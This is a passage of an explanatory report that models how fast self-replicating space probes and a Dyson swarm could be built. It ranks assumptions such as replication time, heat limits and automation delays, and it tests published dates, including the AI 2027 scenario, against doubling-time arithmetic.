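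*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) also starts with a replication time of 500 years. Its probes travel at 0.01*c* between stars 5 light years apart, so they spend as long travelling as replicating, and the frontier initially moves at half their speed. In the model, each copy loses 5 percent of its parent's function, and damaged probes take longer to copy themselves. Copying stops when function falls to 10 percent of the original level, after about 45 generations and 225 light years from the start.

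The 5 percent loss is an assumption in a deliberately simple model, but much smaller losses would also add up. Barlow's plan takes about 1,000 generations, so for the last probes to keep 90 percent of their function, each copy could lose only about 0.01 percent. Barlow defends the reliability of copying by noting that exploring the whole galaxy would take about 4 × 10¹¹ copies, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because accumulated damage depends on the number of successive copies rather than the total.

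Probes that can't copy themselves explore the galaxy much more slowly unless their makers launch a great many. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) finds that eight such probes would take about 3 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) gives 3 million years, apparently misquoting this result. With 256 probes carrying 256 smaller ones each, the time falls to 40–60 million years. For self-replicating probes, *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites times of 4 million to 300 million years, depending on their speed.

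### Launching to every galaxy from one star

Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic plan avoids nearly all the stops. A swarm around the Sun would power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, to send probes straight to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator and, in most versions, a rocket for braking.

The last column of the table shows how long the launches would take if they used all the swarm's power. It assumes that a third of the Sun's output becomes usable power and half of that power goes into the probes' motion.

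| Braking method | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Kinetic energy per probe | Energy for all probes | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |
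| No rocket | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes |

The paper prints the energy of the 1 kg probe ten times too high, but its total is correct. The antimatter total includes the energy needed to make the fuel. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works best for the most distant galaxies.

Braking limits the speed because the fuel needed rises exponentially with the change in speed. To bring 30 grams to a stop from 0.5*c*, a fission rocket has to weigh about 31 tonnes when it starts braking. From 0.99*c*, it would have to weigh more than Jupiter.

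The 30-gram replicator is the boldest assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg base it on natural examples such as acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns, but the replicator would also have to mine asteroids and build a Dyson swarm. With a 500-tonne replicator, the size of the one in Freitas's probe, the launches would take the swarm's full power for 750 to 11,400 years.

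Dust is another weak point. To expect one probe to arrive, the number launched at each galaxy has to be:

probes = e^(distance × cross-section × density of dangerous dust)

For travel to the most distant galaxies at 0.99*c*, this gives 31 probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. At the lower speeds, two are enough. If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, the number needed at 0.99*c* would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that even leaving the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of galaxies, would then be difficult.

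Direct launches would reach nearly every star in two or three generations of replicators. A replicator arriving in a galaxy would build a swarm and send probes to all the galaxy's stars at almost the same time. Crossing the 75,000 light years to the far edge of the Milky Way in 5-light-year hops would instead take 15,000 generations. At 0.5*c*, the direct trip takes 150,000 years, compared with 165,000 for hops with one-year stops and 615,000 with 31-year stops. Direct launches also leave fewer chances for copying errors, but each probe has to survive a much longer flight and then start an industry without help.

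A few stops do help over the longest distances, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at 0.5*c* can reach about 4 billion light years, while one that stops every billion years to accelerate again can reach 7.5 billion, a range that covers more than six times the volume.

### What launch data still affect

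After the crossover, today's production data still affect when the ships depart, but not how fast they travel. At one doubling a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate of today's output shifts every arrival by about ten years, whether the destination is 10 light years away or 10 million.

Replication time has a larger effect. Doubling every five years instead of every year delays a full swarm by about 220 years. That delay is longer than the trip to a star 100 light years away at 0.5*c*, but it is only 0.15 percent of the time needed to cross the galaxy.

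Probes could also leave before the swarm is complete. A thousandth of the swarm, which would exist ten doublings earlier, could supply the energy for all the fission-probe launches in three weeks. Launching a single 35-tonne probe would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 20 months, although nobody could build the probe or its launcher today.

### Whether a few years' delay matters

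Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe puts about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies permanently out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion. A million-year delay would put about 0.02 percent of them out of reach, and a billion-year delay about 20 percent. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. The calculation treats a galaxy settled late as equal to one settled early, and it leaves out rivals.

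Waiting can also bring earlier arrival if ships improve. By Sandberg's formula, switching from speed *v*₁ to a faster *v*₂ over a distance *L* is worthwhile if the delay is less than:

*L* × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

Travelling at 0.55*c* instead of 0.5*c* saves 18 years on a trip to a star 100 light years away, so a ship that waits ten years to launch at the higher speed still arrives first. On a trip to the nearest star, the higher speed saves less than a year.

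Hanson also argues that if probes face a constant risk per light year, colonists at the frontier do best to wait until growth at home begins to slow before launching. While their industry still doubles every year, waiting another year doubles the number of probes they can send.

Short delays matter more when groups from the same star compete. Sandberg assumes, as Hanson does, that nobody can take a place from its first occupant. If two groups' ships are equally fast, a one-year head start wins every contested star, however distant. If they start together, the group with more resources wins by sending the same probes to the same places at higher speed. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but unless it kept them secret, the stronger group could concentrate on them too. Once both groups reach the maximum speed that dust and radiation allow, extra resources no longer make ships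 faster, so the group that starts first wins.

Even so, the first group to launch can arrive second. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80 percent of the solar system's resources and sends ships 200 light years at 0.83*c*, arriving after 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55*c* and would take about 360 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby space, it can arrive in as little as 214 years. It has to gather for at least 7 years to gain enough speed, but for no more than 40 to avoid falling too far behind.

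This advantage depends on using new resources almost immediately. Sandberg cites an estimate from his work with Armstrong that putting them to use takes about 40 years, which would use up the whole window. Replication time could therefore still decide a close race between groups that start from the same place.

Rivals from other galaxies are a weaker reason to hurry. Rational Animations' *Let’s take over the universe in three easy steps* argues that aliens may already be taking galaxies, which leaves humanity less time. Suppose humanity and alien civilizations a billion light years away in every direction all expand at nearly the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, they meet halfway, and a one-year delay by humanity moves the boundary half a light year closer to Earth. Humanity then loses about three parts in a billion of its volume, 15 times the loss in Ord's calculation.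 Even a million-year delay would reduce that volume by only 0.3 percent.

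## Ranking the assumptions by their effect on the timeline

The date of a full swarm depends on a chain of earlier stages:

total time = wait for automation + transition on Earth + seed delivery + (doubling time × doublings in space) + delay from heat

### One projection from today to a full swarm

The wait for automation, ten years in the central case, is the least certain fixed delay. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without people will more likely than not exist within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks 20 years is the shortest plausible wait. In August 2026, Binder thought AI systems were not close to doing all human work.

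Launches keep growing during the wait and surge in its last three years, so this growth adds no time to the total. The economy then doubles twice in 6.6 years. By then Earth could land about 875,000 tonnes a year on the Moon, so a 10,000-tonne seed would be a modest shipment, even if Mercury is harder to reach. Designing, testing and delivering the seed takes another three years, though that figure is a guess.

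In space, a replication time of one year and a construction lag of six months give a doubling time of 0.99 years. The target is a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun with collectors of 100 grams per square metre, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸ tonnes. Growing to that mass from 10,000 tonnes takes 48.6 doublings. (If the colony built its factories first and all the collectors at the end, the total would be about a year longer.)

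| Stage | Calculation | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for full automation | fixed delay | 10.0 |
| Transition on Earth | first doubling 4.3, second 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Seed design and delivery | fixed delay | 3.0 |
| Replication in space | 48.6 doublings × 0.985 years | 47.9 |
| Delay from heat on Mercury | lifting rate stops growing near the end | 0.8 |
| Total | | 68.3 |

The swarm would be finished around 2095. The heat delay is short because the central case assumes 10 percent waste heat and a surface at 2,000 K. A surface at 1,000 K would cause no more delay if radiators in orbit covered 15 times Mercury's area. Forethought estimates that carbon-fibre radiators for orbital data centres could shed 170–360 watts per kilogram, although nobody has used them on a large scale. Even at the lower figure, the radiators would weigh less than a ten-thousandth as much as the swarm, though getting the heat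 to them would still be hard.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table varies one input at a time, holding the others at their central values. The last column gives a short name for the section each range comes from.

Launch growth, starting output, the learning rate for launches and labour's share affect the swarm only through the size of the seed Earth can send. The table shows their largest plausible effect, which assumes the seed scales in proportion to the mass Earth could launch.

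| Input | Fast | Central | Slow | Change in total (years) | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication time in space | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years | −27 / +136 | Materials in space |
| Heat limit (waste heat, surface temperature) | 1%, 2,000 K | 10%, 2,000 K | 10%, 1,000 K | −1 / +50 | Mercury |
| Share of output reinvested in space | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 / +34 | Assumed here |
| Learning by the factories in space | each doubling 5% shorter, down to 3 months | none | none | −26 / 0 | Better technology |
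| Construction lag in space | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | −6 / +11 | Automated factories |
| Wait for full automation | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years | −7 / +10 | Assumed here |
| Seed mass | 1 million tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 100 tonnes | −7 / +7 | Materials in space |
| Seed design and delivery | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | −2 / +7 | Assumed here |
| Time to rise from 90% to full closure | under 10 years | 10 years | 20 years | 0 / +7 | Materials in space |
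| Replication on Earth | cheaper methods | today's methods, day and night | present working hours | −3 / +2 | Automated factories |
| Construction lag on Earth | none | 6 months | 1 year | −2 / +2 | Rocket and satellite output |
| Doubling time of launched mass today | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 11 years | −2 / +2 | Mass launched |
| Saving rate on Earth | 70% | 50% | 30% | −1 / +2 | Rocket and satellite output |
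| Learning rate for launches | 20% | 0% | 0% | −2 / 0 | Learning rates |
| Starting output | double | 2,712 tonnes | half | −1 / +1 | Mass launched |
| Labour's share of cost | 75% | 60% | 25% | −1 / +1 | Labour |

Replication time in space matters most because it applies to nearly 49 doublings, while the Earth inputs apply to only two. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, running factories for their present hours instead of around the clock delays the second doubling of energy output from year 3.8 to year 6.2, before allowing for construction lags. The table's faster case relies on a rough guess that cheaper methods halve the transition time.

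The saving rate affects the timeline much more in space than on Earth. Binder finds that energy output on Earth still doubles within six years if people save only 20 percent, again without lags. A colony that reinvested half its output would grow at little more than half speed through all 48.6 doublings, so the swarm would take 34 years longer.

"Learning rate" can refer to how fast launch costs fall or how fast doubling times in space shorten, and the second affects the timeline far more. By the end of the transition, the total mass ever launched would be about 90 times today's. At a 20 percent learning rate, a given launch budget would then buy about four times as much mass, which would save two years by allowing a larger seed. If experience made each doubling in space 5 percent shorter than the last, down to a minimum of three months, it would save 26 years.

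Closure matters more than its place in the table suggests, because an industry that never reached full closure would never finish the swarm. Suppose Earth could launch 440 million tonnes a year, the most in the earlier example, and land a quarter of it. For the last doubling to take a year, imports could not exceed about 40 micrograms per tonne of new equipment. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* predicts fully independent factories only in the distant future, built by a civilization that already has a Dyson sphere. If full closure does have to wait until after a Dyson sphere is built, the central projection fails altogether.

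The table can also miss inputs that the model leaves out. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if it isn't at the first. If limited chip production slowed ten of the doublings in space to two years each, the swarm would take ten years longer.

The total is about 17 years with all the fast values and about 500 with all the slow ones. Neither combination is likely, but the assumptions are too uncertain to estimate the date to within a decade.

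### Inputs that change together

The effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. In the central case, halving the replication time saves nearly 18 years and halving the construction lag saves about 6. If the replication time is already three months, the same changes save 5.4 and 4.6 years, so the two inputs are almost equally important, although the table ranks them far apart. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that giving each industry its own lag did not substantially change Binder's headline growth rate, so a good estimate of the average lag may be enough.

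The savings from two optimistic assumptions can also overlap. A three-month replication time saves 27 years and learning in space saves 26, but together they save only 33 because doublings still can't take less than three months.

Seed mass and closure interact even more strongly. Suppose the colony makes 90 percent of its own parts and Earth can land 875,000 tonnes a year. The colony reaches the import limit when it weighs about 12 million tonnes, whatever the size of its seed. A colony with a larger seed reaches that mass sooner and then spends longer at the import limit before full closure.

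| Seed | Import limit reached | Mass after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | year 17 | 42 million tonnes |
| 10,000 tonnes | year 10 | 99 million tonnes |
| 1 million tonnes | year 4 | 156 million tonnes |

The largest seed finishes the swarm 13 years before the smallest if the colony achieves full closure before reaching the limit, but only about two years before it if full closure takes 20 years in every case. The largest seed may well reach full closure sooner because it can carry a chip plant and more specialized machines, but then the gain comes from what the seed contains rather than its mass.

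The delay caused by the heat limit depends on collector mass. The strict limit of 10 percent waste heat at 1,000 K adds 50 years in the table, but would add only about two years with 10-gram collectors. At Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92 kilograms, even the central heat assumption would add more than a century.

Replication times on Earth and in space would probably change together too, since both depend on how well robots can build factories. Earth's replication time has little direct effect on the total, but it would be the best available evidence for the replication time in space, which is the most important input. If automated factories on Earth took five years to copy themselves, a one-year replication time on Mercury would be hard to believe. Forecasters would learn more about the date of a swarm from watching the first few factories copy themselves than from another decade of launch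 statistics.

### How the ranking changes with the target

Launch statistics matter much more for nearby targets. The second target in the table is the number of satellites SpaceX would have to launch each year to maintain its proposed network of a million orbital data centres. The table assumes that the average satellite will weigh the same as it does today.

| Target | Central estimate | Largest changes (years) |
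|---|---|---|
| Ten times the mass launched in 2025 | 9 years | Wait for automation −5 / +2; launch growth −2 / +2 |
| 200,000 satellites a year | 11 years | Wait for automation −5 / +6; launch growth −1 / +1 |
| Swarm that matches Earth's 2019 energy use | 17 years | Wait for automation −7 / +10; space hardware stopping at 1% of the economy +7; replication on Earth −3 / +2 |
| Full swarm | 68 years | Replication in space −27 / +136; heat limit −1 / +50; reinvestment in space 0 / +34 |

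Today's growth rate has little effect on when we reach the nearest target, launching ten times as much mass, only because automation arrives after ten years in the projection and then determines growth. If automation takes 20 years, the target is 7 to 19 years away, depending on today's growth rate. Launch data are therefore most useful to someone who expects slow AI progress or cares about the next decade.

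The Earth-scale swarm needs no factories in space. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it would weigh about 4 million tonnes, and the automated economy could launch that much within a year or so of its second doubling. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* projects that its Mars-based version would start in the late 2030s and match Earth's energy use by 2090. This date is later because the paper doesn't assume an industrial explosion.

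### Checking someone else's projection

Five questions are usually enough to test a published date:

1. What doubles? It could be annual output, the stock of machines, the whole economy or a single product. A processing delay or a product's build time is not a doubling time.
2. What is the starting amount, and is it measured in the same units as the target?
3. How many doublings separate them? Multiply that number by the stated doubling time, then add the fixed delays.
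4. What stops the growth? Check imports, materials, energy, heat and whether anyone wants the product.
5. Does the date survive reasonable changes to the inputs? If changing the doubling time within its plausible range moves the result by 30 years, a date given to the nearest year is too precise.

The third question can also be worked backward, from a build time to the doubling time it implies. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* suggests that building a swarm would probably take much longer than a thousand years, and notes that cathedrals and the Great Wall took centuries. A thousand years spread over 48.6 doublings gives a doubling time of about 21 years, close to that of today's world economy. The paper's estimate is reasonable if industry never grows faster than it does now.

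Some claims give no growth rate for production. Epoch AI, for example, quotes Cotra's expectation that an AI civilization would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. That claim is about how soon the technologies would be invented.

In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, superhuman AI runs the economy by 2028, and by 2035 "trillions of tons" of planetary material form rings of satellites around the Sun.

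The scenario's doubling time is for an economy of robots and factories on Earth, and would be about a year if that economy were fully independent and shorter while it could trade with people. The scenario gives no starting mass for industry in space, but robots are spreading through the solar system when the 2030s begin. If they have a million tonnes of equipment at the start of 2030, reaching a target of three trillion tonnes in five years would take 21.5 doublings, or one every 2.8 months. Starting with 100 million tonnes would still require one every four months.

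At one doubling a year, a million tonnes would grow to 32 million by 2035 and wouldn't reach three trillion until 2051, so the claim requires much faster growth than the scenario's own figure for 2028. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect doubling times to fall, perhaps eventually to weeks, and cite plants and insects as precedents. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time, down to a minimum of one month, reaching three trillion tonnes would take about five and a half years. The date is possible under those assumptions, but they are close to the most optimistic in the literature.

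Chips and full closure are the more likely obstacles to this project, because the colony would have only a few years to learn to make everything itself. Heat wouldn't stop it. Even under the strict heat limit, machines could lift the three trillion tonnes, about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass, in 11 minutes.

The rings would also be far smaller than a full swarm. At 100 grams per square metre, they would catch less than a millionth of the Sun's light, which is still millions of times the world's present energy use. A full swarm would need about 20 more doublings, which would take nearly five years at one doubling every 2.8 months, or 20 years at one a year.

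The 2035 date for the rings depends on a doubling time of three months. A doubling time of one year, which is well within the range of published estimates, would move it to 2051, even if superhuman AI arrives when the scenario assumes.
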